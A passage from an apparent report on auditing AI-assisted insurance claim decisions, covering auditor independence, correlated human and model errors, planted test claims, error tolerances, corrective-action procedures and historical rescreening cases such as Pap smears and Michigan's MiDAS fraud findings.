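IEEE grades five ways of organising the work. The strictest uses an organisation separate from the developer, and regulations generally require this for software whose failure could kill people or cause very large losses. In a weaker form, the developer checks its own software, preferably with staff who did not work on it. IEEE considers all three kinds of independence compromised by this arrangement but counts the staff's knowledge of the system as a benefit.

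An internal audit department that answers to the insurer's board is in a better position than that, because the claims department controls neither its budget nor its findings. But Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits of AI easily become "safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards. They are writing mainly about AI developers, but an insurer's board also has reasons to prefer good news. An outside firm would have more managerial and financial independence, but not necessarily more technical independence.

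Auditors can lose technical independence without noticing. If the reviewers' model summarises a 60-page medical file for them, it may leave out the same page it missed when it accepted the draft. Using the reviewers' prompt is just as risky. If the prompt required six weeks of physiotherapy before any knee scan, but the policy exempted locked knees, auditors who relied on the prompt would uphold every wrong refusal it caused. So they should read the policy itself. Reference data can also be wrong, as the insurer's file was in the knee claim.

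IEEE allows checkers to share some tools with developers if the checkers first test whether errors in the tools could hide errors in the software. It makes an exception for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, but a commercial language model that changes every few months hardly fits that description. The insurer's auditors could test a summarising model on files whose decisive page they already know.

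The standard suggests building a second version of a program and comparing the results, because two independent sources are unlikely to produce similar errors. This is probably too optimistic, since Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, described earlier, had already found otherwise. There is some practical support for a fresh look, though. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives exposed problems in Space Shuttle and International Space Station software well into operations, even though some of its best engineers had worked on those projects. The report appears in an account of why NASA needs independent checkers, so it is more an argument for them than a measurement of how much they help.

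### How auditors can use AI

Auditors can safely use software to remove the refusal letter from a file or to put their answer next to the insurer's. Using a model to help decide the claim is riskier, and the result may depend on whether the auditor decides before seeing the model's answer.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others entered their own diagnoses first. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. They examined 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The overlap in recommended next steps was also higher when the model answered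 second, at 52% compared with 24%.

The researchers chose this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The sample is small and newer models may behave differently, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to ignore. An auditor who tells a model "I would refuse this scan" and asks for a second opinion may just get their own opinion back. If the auditor wants a model's view, the model should work from the file alone, and the auditor should record their own answer before reading the model's.

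A model also should not choose which sampled claims the auditors read. The third reviewer in the previous section flags only about 18% of the wrong decisions that the first two accepted. If the auditors drew 3,000 claims at random but read only those the third reviewer flagged, they would find two or three of the 14 errors and report an error rate of about 0.08% instead of 0.48%.

Models can also make mistakes when they compare an auditor's answer with a released text. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026), two people checked 60 answers that a model had marked as right or wrong, and the model agreed with their final judgment on 50. Most of the correct answers it rejected used a paraphrase or an alternative name. In an audit of hospital letters, for example, a model might report an error because the auditor wrote "paracetamol" and the letter says "acetaminophen". A person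 should therefore check each difference the model reports before it counts as an error, along with a random sample of the letters the model passed.

### Do people catch what models miss?

Even an auditor who doesn't use AI may make the same mistakes as the models. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Zöller and colleagues compared more than 40,000 responses from physicians with those of five models on 2,133 written cases. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did. This fits Kohli's finding that people's errors overlap less than models' do.

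When a blinded audit checks a payment amount, two different wrong answers would send the claim to a second auditor. This check doesn't help when the choice is between paying and refusing, because there is only one way to be wrong, so two wrong answers would match.

The same study gives less reason to expect physicians to know the answer when a model doesn't. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34% of cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% of the cases that this model missed. The physician and the model therefore both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.3, similar to many of the correlations between models.

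Groups of five physicians did better, listing the correct diagnosis in 55% of the cases that the best model missed. The insurer could not afford five auditors for each of 3,000 claims, but it could convene a group for the few on which two auditors disagree.

Diagnosing an illness from a written case is probably harder than deciding most insurance claims, so the insurer's auditors may do better than these physicians. The physicians also had no access to later evidence, which is the auditors' main advantage. They received the same text as the models, and the board had checked that every case contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis.

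Mammography also provides evidence on the reverse question of whether software catches what people miss. Jiang and colleagues tested two image-reading models on the cancers described above. The better model detected 83% of the cancers that the original radiologists had missed and 90% of the others. The other model detected 80% and 87%. Each model was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if the radiologists had also missed it. Both models also did worse when two experts disagreed about where the tumour was.

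So some tumours are hard for both people and software to see, but the models still found most of those that two people had overlooked. That result depended partly on adapting the models to local images. Before that adaptation, the better model detected only 68.5% of the missed cancers. The models are image classifiers rather than language models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a person would catch a language model's mistake in a claim file. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing a model with a person helps, but that the insurer should not expect the person's errors to be independent of the models'.

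### A proposal for measuring the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before they adopt a model. In their "paired-error audit", a clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The model works from the same information, and the hospital scores both against a reference standard that it chose in advance. The researchers have not run such an audit, and they know of no hospital that has published one.

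Their worked example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15 of 1,000 cases (1.5%), which is 2.1 times as many. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which excludes 0.71%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

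Although the clinician misses twice as many of the model's errors as expected, the formula for the joint miss rate gives a correlation of only about 0.1. The clinician still catches 60 of the model's 75 errors, compared with about 68 if their errors were independent. A hospital should look at these counts as well as the ratio, because a large ratio can describe very few cases when both error rates are low.

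The researchers suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital would have to examine more cases or restrict where it uses the model. The researchers calculate that even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals have the resources to establish the right answer in 20,000 cases, so most would need a looser limit.

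An insurer could use the same four categories after release, with the auditor's first-stage answer in place of the clinician's. It would also need an answer from another source when the auditor and the models agree. In the example, a hospital that sought a second opinion only on disagreements would recheck 140 cases and miss the 15 in which both were wrong. The audit of the knee claim has the same weakness, because the coordinator sends only differences to the second auditor.

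Also sending some of the agreed claims to a second auditor would help very little. Suppose a sample of 3,000 claims contains 14 wrong decisions, and the first auditors overlook three of them. Those three are then among nearly 3,000 claims that look correct, so a second auditor who re-read 300 of these at random would have only about a 27% chance of coming across even one.

### When the auditors are wrong

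Auditors can also reject decisions that were right. If they rejected 1% of correct decisions, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false findings alongside the 14 real errors, and the estimated error rate would be 1.5%, about three times the true rate. This is the main reason to send every difference to a second auditor. If the second auditor upheld only a tenth of the false findings, about three would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 0.57%.

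Errors that auditors miss are harder to deal with, because nobody looks at those claims again. People generally miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. At an error rate of 0.48% and an hour per claim, an auditor would find a wrong decision only once every five or six weeks. An auditor who goes that long between errors may well stop looking carefully.

Blinding should reduce this problem, because a blinded auditor decides whether to pay a claim rather than looking for a mistake, and both payments and refusals are common. But blinding doesn't make auditors more familiar with unusual policy terms. An auditor who sees the exception for a locked knee once a year may forget it and make the same error as the models.

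The insurer can measure how often its auditors miss errors by planting claims whose right answers it already knows. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The coordinator would choose old claims that both model reviewers had wrongly accepted, change the names and dates, and mix them into the sample. The auditors should know that the sample contains planted claims, but not which ones. The coordinator must remove the planted claims before calculating the error rate.

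Suppose the coordinator plants 50 wrong decisions and the auditors catch 40, or 80%. Among the 3,000 real claims, they find 11 errors, and a second auditor has removed any false findings. The uncorrected rate is 11 ÷ 3,000 = 0.37%, or 336 wrong decisions in the month. To allow for the errors that the auditors missed, the insurer divides by the share they caught:

corrected error rate = 0.37% ÷ 0.80 = 0.46%

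That is about 420 wrong decisions, close to the true figure of 440. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section with a false alarm rate of zero. The correction is uncertain because 50 planted claims are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The Wilson interval for 40 out of 50 is 67% to 89%, which gives a range of 379 to 502 wrong decisions. That range doesn't account for chance variation in which 3,000 claims the insurer drew.

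The planted claims also have to be as hard to catch as the real shared errors. If the coordinator made up obvious mistakes, the auditors would catch nearly all of them and the insurer would correct its estimate too little. Errors from previous audits are more realistic but still too easy as a group, because an auditor has already caught each one. Claims whose errors came to light in other ways, such as an appeal or a hospital's corrected records, make a better test.

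Real shared errors could be much harder to catch than planted ones, just as the physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study did much worse on the cases that the best model missed. If the insurer's auditors caught 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, they would find about seven errors in the sample. After correcting for the 80% catch rate, they would report roughly 275 wrong decisions instead of 440.

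## What happens after an audit finds errors

Suppose the insurer's auditors catch all 14 wrong decisions in their sample of 3,000, and a second auditor confirms each one. The insurer can correct those 14 at once, for example by approving the knee scan or refunding the customer if she has already paid for it. But about 426 other customers received wrong decisions in the same month, and whatever caused the errors may still be producing more.

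Regulated sectors already have procedures for correcting the errors an audit finds. FDA's *Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure*, part of an international audit programme for medical devices, lists the usual steps: review the fault, find its cause, decide what would stop it recurring, make that change, record it and verify that it worked. US health insurers and mortgage lenders follow similar steps, under rules that long predate language models.

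### Medicare's timetable

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) audits the private insurers that run Medicare plans for older and disabled Americans. CMS's *Routine Program Audit Process Overview* (2025) sets out when each step of these audits should happen.

| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the cause | Insurer | Within 2 business days of CMS's request |
| List everyone affected | Insurer | Within 10 business days of CMS's request |
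| Classify the finding | CMS | In a draft report, about 60 days after fieldwork ends |
| Submit a correction plan | Insurer | Within 30 days of the final report |
| Test whether the correction worked | CMS or an independent auditor | Within 180 days of CMS accepting the plans |

CMS asks what caused an error and how many people it affected before deciding how serious the finding is. That order makes sense because one wrong refusal could be an isolated error or one of thousands. CMS then classes the finding as an "observation", which needs no correction plan, or as "corrective action required". A separate class covers insurers that fail to produce accurate data for the audit.

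An insurer should act on errors before the paperwork is complete, because on this timetable the correction plan isn't due until almost four months after fieldwork ends. A fault that causes 220 wrong decisions a month would affect more than 800 further customers in that time.

### Setting a tolerance

Before it sees the result, the board should decide what error rate it will tolerate. Otherwise it may choose one that the result happens to meet. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the insurer has clearly failed, since the 95% interval from its sample runs from 0.28% to 0.78%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the result is ambiguous, because the auditors found 0.47% but the true rate could well be higher than 0.5%. The board also has to decide in advance whether the estimate or the top of the interval must meet the limit. Using the top is safer for customers, but the auditors then have to read more claims to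 show that a good process meets the limit.

US health authorities have used a much cruder rule for healthcare providers that settle civil cases with the government. According to the *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), some older settlements require a reviewer to check 50 randomly chosen paid claims. If the net overpayment is at least 5% of the amount paid for those claims, the reviewer must take a larger sample and examine the billing system. With so few claims, the result depends heavily on chance. A provider with a true error rate of exactly 5% would escape the larger review about 54% of the time if all claims were for the same amount and every error were a full overpayment. Newer settlements require a sample of 100 claims and set no threshold, and the reviewer looks for the cause of every overpayment.

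The 5% measure would also be a poor fit for the insurer because underpayments cancel out overpayments. And it covers only paid claims, so the knee claim could never count as an error.

A single error tolerance for all decisions can hide a high error rate in one group of them. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models that search the web to complete a database of corporate events, with a rule that accepts the records least likely to be wrong. Only 3.7% of the accepted records from Gemini 3.6 Flash were wrong, mostly because the model was good at recognising when there was no event to record. Among accepted records that did involve an event, 44% to 71% were wrong, depending on the model. The insurer could have the same problem if thousands of routine payments were correct but most refusals of one rare treatment were wrong.

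It therefore needs a separate tolerance for the errors that do the most harm. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, and its *QC Self Assessment Worksheet* (2025) asks them to set a target defect rate for at least the most severe defects and to document why they chose that rate.

### Finding the cause and the other customers

Suppose seven of the 14 wrong decisions are refusals like the knee claim, where the file lacked a physiotherapy record. The auditors' two-stage reading has already shown that the models did not misread these files. The insurer then checks each step of the process, much as HHS OIG describes for a billing error, where the reviewer checks the original code, then its entry into the system, then the software that converts it. The insurer finds that the clinics had sent the records, but its own intake software had stopped attaching them to claims after an update, a fault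 that buying better reviewers would not have fixed.

Faults like this are common in ordinary insurance systems. In CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, one insurer's software for recognising duplicate requests failed after system updates, so the insurer processed appeals incorrectly. Weekend processing of eligibility files temporarily ended some members' coverage. CMS also warns insurers not to refuse necessary services based on summaries of medical records.

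If the models had misread complete files, the team could rerun the logged versions on those files and change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the prompt. It would need to run each version several times, because models can give different answers to the same input.

Faults that cause fewer errors are harder to spot. A fault that caused a tenth of the month's errors would account for 44 wrong decisions, and a sample of 3,000 has only about a 42% chance of containing two or more of them. If the sample contains only one, the auditors could easily treat it as an isolated slip.

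Once the insurer knows the cause, it can do a look-back, which means searching past decisions for the same error. It searches for claims where a clinic sent a physiotherapy record that the software failed to attach. Suppose it finds 900 such claims from one month, of which 220 were decided wrongly. At ten minutes each, claims staff can decide all 900 again in 150 hours. The auditors needed 3,000 hours to find 14 errors, so the look-back is a much faster way to find customers who are owed a correction. But it finds only errors with this cause, and about 220 errors with other causes remain from that month.

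The search should go back to the date of the software update, which may be well before the month the auditors sampled. CMS's version runs from the start of the audited period to the date of its request, so it could miss people affected earlier. If an insurer can't work out who was affected, CMS reports that the fault affected an unknown number of people.

Medicare's rule on overpayments to healthcare providers focuses more on the cause of the error. Under eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, a provider normally has 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it. The rule suspends this deadline while the provider investigates in good faith whether the "same or similar cause" produced other overpayments, for up to 180 days from the first discovery. The provider must repay any overpayment it identifies within six years of receiving it.

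With AI-written text, a look-back may be as simple as searching for a phrase. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts blindly reviewed 100 statements that an AI verifier had accepted and found five wrong. Two answers contained the same mistake, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Searching the other accepted statements for "175" would take seconds, but it would miss most of the errors, since the researchers estimated that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted statements were wrong (95% interval 95 to 963).

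The insurer must also check its corrections. *KLEAR* (2026) reports that people found defects in 49 of 301 Korean test questions that had passed every check by language models. Revision fixed 35 of the 49. The researchers discarded the other 14, eight of which failed a criterion they had met before revision. If the insurer uses a model to redraft its wrong refusals, a person should read the new letters before they go out.

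### Pausing release and reading more

Until the intake fault is fixed, the insurer can stop automatic release for the affected decisions only. If 1,500 of the agreed decisions each month are refusals of scans, claims staff could read those in 250 hours, compared with more than 15,000 hours for the whole agreed set. They would also need the missing records, or they would approve the same wrong refusals.

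Someone must have the authority to order the pause. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects views on this subject from three workshops and 87 publications. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger corrective action, but one said it was unclear what should happen after an anomaly was detected, and another asked who could act on a finding. The insurer should settle both questions before the audit by naming the person who can stop release and the results that require them to do so.

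Medicare has a documented process for increasing and reducing review. Under CMS's *Targeted Probe and Educate*, contractors pick healthcare providers with high error rates or unusual billing and check 20 to 40 of their claims. A provider with denied claims receives training and has at least 45 days to improve before the next round. After three unsuccessful rounds, CMS may order a review of every claim before payment. A provider that passes is normally not reviewed on that topic again for at least a year, unless its billing changes significantly. According to *Targeted Probe and Educate (TPE)*, published by the contractor Noridian, the rounds of 20 to 40 claims also take place before payment.

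Another contractor, CGS, may stop early if the provider has improved and its error rate is below 25%, according to its *Targeted Probe and Educate (TPE)*. That limit is for providers already suspected of billing badly and would be far too loose for the insurer. Three rounds also give a provider several chances to pass by luck, as in the monthly test described earlier. A provider that always got 30% of its claims wrong would score below 25% in about 28% of rounds of 30 claims, and in at least one of three rounds 63% of the time. CGS's requirement for improvement gives some protection, but a provider can also appear to improve by luck. Before the insurer ends a pause, it should require a sample large enough to show that the fault has gone.

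The insurer can also increase its sampling before an audit finds anything. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs recommends a baseline rate of review that rises automatically after events such as a model change, a spike in complaints or a new product. He also wants insurers to show the evidence whenever they reduce the rate. This is one commentator's opinion, but it's a reasonable answer to a question that Rao and colleagues list as open, whether people should check a system on a schedule or in response to events.

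### Two ways to spend 3,000 hours

Human time is the main constraint on this work. Rao and colleagues identify scaling up human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier. They also cite warnings in the literature that people may not keep up with AI systems, and that the correct answers needed to check outputs after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. Their report records expert opinion and does not measure how much people miss.

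Arthurs gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while its review team stays the same size. If the team still reads 100 decisions a week, it now reads 2% of them instead of 10%. It can then stop only a fifth as large a share of errors before release, but it can estimate the error rate with almost the same precision.

The insurer can also spend its 3,000 hours either reading decisions before release or auditing them afterwards. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen decisions that the model reviewers agreed on before release, they stop about 14 of the month's 440 errors. A random 3.3% of the decisions contains about 3.3% of the errors, so by Gulati and Wunder's identity the error rate among the unread decisions stays at 0.48%. Auditing the same 3,000 afterwards prevents none of that month's errors, but if the audit exposes the intake fault behind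 half of them, fixing that fault prevents about 220 errors a month from then on.

| Use of 3,000 hours | Errors stopped that month | Errors prevented in each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample before release | 14 | 0, unless someone traces a cause |
| Read 3,000 decisions from the riskiest tenth before release | 72 | 0, unless someone traces a cause |
| Audit afterwards and fix a cause behind half the errors | 0 | 220 |
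| Audit afterwards and find no common cause | 0 | 0 |

The 72 in the table is based on the useful risk score from the sampling example. There is some direct evidence that choosing cases by risk saves review time. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to work out when patients had moved to a new line of treatment. Clinicians had to review 81.9% of the patients in random order to bring the remaining errors down to 5%, but only 44.6% when the researchers' method chose whom to review next. The full group had only 136 patients, and errors were much more common than in the insurer's agreed set.

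Checking before release is better when the harm can't be undone. Paying later can make up for a wrongly refused payment, but not for a cancer that grew while the patient waited. Reading a random sample would still miss about 97% of wrongful refusals of treatment too. If the model reviewers agree on 1,000 decisions a month about urgent treatment, staff should read all of them before release, which would take about 170 hours.

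Reading decisions before release is also better when errors have no common cause. If the 14 errors came from 14 unrelated misreadings, the insurer could still use the audit to estimate its error rate and compensate 14 people, but there might be no underlying fault to fix. Reading the same decisions before release would at least have stopped those 14 errors.

The later audit also loses some of its advantage if it is slow. CMS reports that it cut the average time to close an audit from 219 days to 150 in 2025, partly by checking simple corrections without a full new audit. At the insurer, the intake fault would cause 1,100 more wrong decisions in five months, although the insurer could fix the software well before the audit closed. Delay is worst for faults in the models themselves, because the insurer may have replaced the model by the time it understands the fault. The intake fault would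 remain after a change of model, so even a late fix would be useful.

### Holding a random sample before release

The insurer could combine the two approaches by holding back a random sample of agreed decisions until independent people have decided them again. It should choose the sample after the reviewers have given their verdicts, so that nobody can treat the sampled decisions differently before then. If people read 3,000 decisions this way, they stop the same 14 errors and still learn the error rate, provided the insurer counts the 14 as errors after correcting them.

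The bigger benefit is finding faults sooner. If the held sample reveals the intake fault three months earlier than a later audit would, the insurer can avoid about 660 wrong decisions. Even a sample of 1,000 would have about a 69% chance of containing at least two errors from that fault.

But 3,000 customers would have to wait for their decisions, and some useful evidence, such as an appeal or a corrected hospital record, wouldn't exist yet. Reading the held sample would also become part of the release process, so it would be in-line verification. The insurer could hold 1,000 decisions and leave the other 2,000 for auditors to read later.

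Mortgage lenders already use a mixed design, though they choose the loans differently. Fannie Mae's *Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires a monthly review of some loans before closing, by people who had no part in making them. Lenders choose these loans largely by risk. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) also requires lenders to review a random sample after closing, either 10% of loans or a statistically valid number, and use it to calculate their defect rate. They must also review loans chosen for risk, but can't substitute these for the random ones, and must finish the whole cycle within 90 days.

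The random and targeted reviews support each other. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) suggests using the random results to identify the main causes of defects, then choosing more loans with those characteristics for targeted review. The insurer could likewise have staff read all refusals of scans until it has repaired the intake software.

Staff still need to review some randomly chosen cases because software can't flag errors it can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff could also review unflagged ones. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, other types of error went unflagged.

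### Auditing again

After the insurer repairs the software, it needs to check whether the repair worked. CMS's follow-up audits examine actual transactions and do not measure whether the insurer fully carried out its plan. A consultant who helped with the correction can't do these audits. CMS advises auditors to choose at least ten cases related to the original cause for each finding.

Reading ten decisions after the repair would be enough for the insurer to detect that it had failed completely. Before the repair, 220 of the 900 decisions with an unattached record were wrong each month. If the repair did nothing, ten such decisions would all be right only about 6% of the time. But if it removed half the errors, all ten would be right about 27% of the time, so the insurer should read at least 30 to detect a partial failure.

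It also needs a new random sample, because the targeted one can't reveal other faults. The random sample is less useful for judging the repair. If the error rate halved, a sample of 3,000 would contain about seven errors instead of 14, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

The insurer will want to use the 14 known errors to improve its reviewers, perhaps by adding them to the prompt as examples. It can't then use the same 14 to show that the reviewers have improved, because they may have learned only those cases. Even without memorisation, reviewers can do worse on new records than on the ones used to tune them. *DelistBench* set the acceptance rule for GPT-5.6 Luna to give a 5% error rate on one set of records, and the rule gave 6.8% on another. Two other models stayed below 5% on the new records, but only testing on those records could show which models met the target.

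Using all 14 errors for tuning is better than holding some back for a later test, because 14 are too few to divide usefully. The next sample should then come from decisions made after the change. Similarly, when CMS orders an additional round of claim reviews, the round must cover services provided at least 45 days after the previous round's training.

A new version of the drafting model or of either reviewer also requires a new sample, even if the insurer has changed nothing else. Before switching, the insurer can still run the new version on the 3,000 audited claims, and auditors need to examine only the decisions that differ. This takes little work and can catch an obvious decline in performance, but it can't give the new error rate because the old sample contains only drafts that both old reviewers accepted. It leaves out any wrong drafts that an old reviewer flagged but its replacement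 would accept.

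## What later reviews have found that earlier checks missed

The insurer is imaginary, but real organisations have gone back over outputs that had passed their checks. Their findings are relevant to three separate claims: that a later review finds errors, that it finds errors which several earlier checks all missed, and that it finds enough of them to justify its cost. Almost any review supports the first claim. There is less evidence on the other two, and nearly all of it concerns people or older software rather than language models.

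### Rescreening Pap smears

In a Pap smear test, a laboratory specialist called a cytotechnologist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for cancer or precancerous changes. In 1988, after news reports of careless laboratories, Congress passed a law whose regulations require US laboratories to recheck slides from at least 10% of the cases they read as negative, including some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist rescreens the slides before the results go out, so this is in-line verification rather than an output audit. It is still relevant because researchers have measured how often a second reader finds what the first one missed.

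The usual measure is the false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides that a laboratory reads as negative. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), written for health officials dealing with a failing laboratory, gives an example. A laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more. Its false-negative rate is 5 ÷ 25 = 20%, even though 99.5% of its negative reports were right. CDC treats a rate above 20% as a possible sign of trouble and says that only random rescreening can measure it.

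Published false negative rates range from under 1% to 93%, according to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*. Some researchers re-read only slides from women later diagnosed with cancer or a serious precancer, which contain more misses. But studies of ordinary slides also disagree. An independent laboratory that rescreened more than a million slides, drawn at random over 15 years, put its rate at 4% to 11%. A study of 19,474 consecutive slides at two university medical centres found a rate of 30%, although it counted only definite lesions, while the laboratory also counted cells of uncertain significance. One possible reason for the disagreement is that some second readers search much more carefully than others.

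*The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) measured how often second readers miss abnormal slides, using results from a 25,124-slide clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that reads slides. Routine manual rescreening found 11 abnormal slides and missed 73% of those it should have caught, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. Rescreening by AutoPap found 80 and missed 34%.

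Rescreening a random 10% of negative slides finds few of the missed abnormal ones. Even a perfect reader would find only about 10% of them, and a reader who catches 27% of the missed slides in the sample would find 2.7% of the total. If the laboratory initially missed 24% of abnormal slides, that second reader would reduce the miss rate to about 23.4%. In the trial, manual rescreening lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 5.7 points for AutoPap.

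The second readers missed 73% of the abnormal slides that the first readers had missed. If they would have missed about 24% of abnormal slides in ordinary work, as the first readers did, the correlation between the two groups' errors is about 0.64, higher than most of the figures for pairs of language models. Some of that correlation must come from difficulty, since anybody can overlook a slide with only a few abnormal cells. Some may come from expectation, because rescreeners know that a colleague has already called every slide negative and is nearly always right. Blinding the insurer's auditors to the earlier verdicts would help with expectation but not with difficulty.

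Second readers missed so many abnormal slides that laboratories looked better than they were. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) says that most US laboratories reported from their rescreening that they found well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. A laboratory that finds 95 abnormal slides, then five more when it rescreens all its negatives, will report 95%. If its rescreeners catch only 27% of misses, it originally missed about 19 abnormal slides and found 84% of them.

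The 2009 paper favours putting the quick check first. In rapid prescreening, a colleague spends 45 to 90 seconds on each slide before the full reading, and the full reader doesn't know the colleague's answer. The laboratory can then use the abnormal slides that the full reader finds to work out how often the quick reader misses one, and correct for this. The McGill University Health Center in Montreal prescreened 51,792 cases. After correction, the proportion of abnormal cases found was 85% and 88% in two successive eight-month periods. Rates for individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%.

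Even so, no pathologist saw the slides that both readers called negative. The correction therefore has the same weakness as capture-recapture.

British laboratories preferred a quick second look at every negative slide. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that this was as good at preventing false negatives as rereading 10% of slides at normal speed. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their reviewers by mixing in slides known to be abnormal, much as the insurer's coordinator plants old claims.

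*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three methods on roughly 6,100 smears in Brazil. Rapid prescreening found 132 additional abnormal smears, a review of smears chosen by clinical risk found 32, and a 10% random review found seven. The random review found so few largely because it covered only a tenth of the negative smears. At the same rate, a review of all of them would have found about 70.

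All these methods involve rereading the same slide. If the abnormal cells never reached it, no reader can find them, just as no auditor could approve the knee scan from the insurer's original file. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* calls rapid review "an unverified reference test" because it is another subjective reading that nobody checks against tissue.

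A later diagnosis can lead reviewers to mistakes that survived repeated screening. In one study in CDC's table, reviewers re-read 123 smears from 20 women who had each had at least three negative results before a diagnosis of cancer or a serious precancer. About 28 of the smears contained a lesion. However, each smear was a new sample, so the repeated screening did not recheck the same slide, and readers who know the diagnosis may see more on a slide. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, guarded against that bias when they audited negative slides from Polish women who developed cervical cancer within 42 months. They mixed in two other slides for each one, and three experienced pathologists read the whole set independently. The audit classed some of the women's slides as truly negative, so a more careful first reading of those slides would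 not have helped.

### Outside reviews of US cytology laboratories

US cytology also had a check much closer to an output audit. The federal agency that enforced the rules hired an independent contractor to visit laboratories, re-read a random sample of their past slides and compare its findings with the results they had reported. The contractor read at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly volume and never fewer than 100 slides. In fiscal years 1989 to 1996 it visited 263 laboratories and found serious deficiencies at 108. The agency restricted or withdrew the certificates or Medicare participation of 32.

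The contractor inspected management and quality control as well as slides, and some visits followed complaints, so the 41% is not the share of laboratories that misread slides. The samples were too small to measure how many abnormal slides a laboratory missed. If 0.5% of negative reports are wrong, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong report.

In 1993 one of these visits led a Rhode Island hospital to close its laboratory temporarily and review almost 30,000 slides. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases, and CDC cites this as evidence that rescreening every slide is rarely productive. CDC prefers to invite the women back for a new smear, which can also reveal a lesion that the old smear did not sample. But the remaining 0.6% is about 180 wrong results. In an example CDC gives, a laboratory whose negative reports were 99.5% right had still missed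 a fifth of the abnormal slides.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. In many cases the agency imposed a penalty without any of its staff reviewing the accusation first. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first state review covered only some of the program's findings and judged 93% of those wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then called for a review of all the program's findings.

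The agency then re-examined every case from the period in which it had penalised someone who did not appeal. It checked whether the person had received too much money and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud. According to the State of Michigan, there were 62,784 such cases. The program alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The program had started the other 22,589 and then passed them to an investigator. Across both groups, the agency reversed 70% and refunded $20.8 million, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

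These figures imply that the agency also reversed about 43% of the cases that went to an investigator. So the later review found errors that both an automated check and a person had missed. The difference between 85% and 43% doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because the cases they received may have been different from the start.

Appeals had exposed few of the mistakes. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, even though people wrongly accused of fraud have a strong reason to object. The insurer's customers would probably appeal a refused scan even less often, so the insurer can learn very little about its error rate from a low number of appeals.

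The reviewers worked for the agency that had made the accusations, so the review was not independent. They looked only at people the agency had accused, so they could not have learned how much fraud the program missed. A reversal also did not necessarily mean that the person had received the right benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), lists the absence of any overpayment as the reason for only 5% of reversals.

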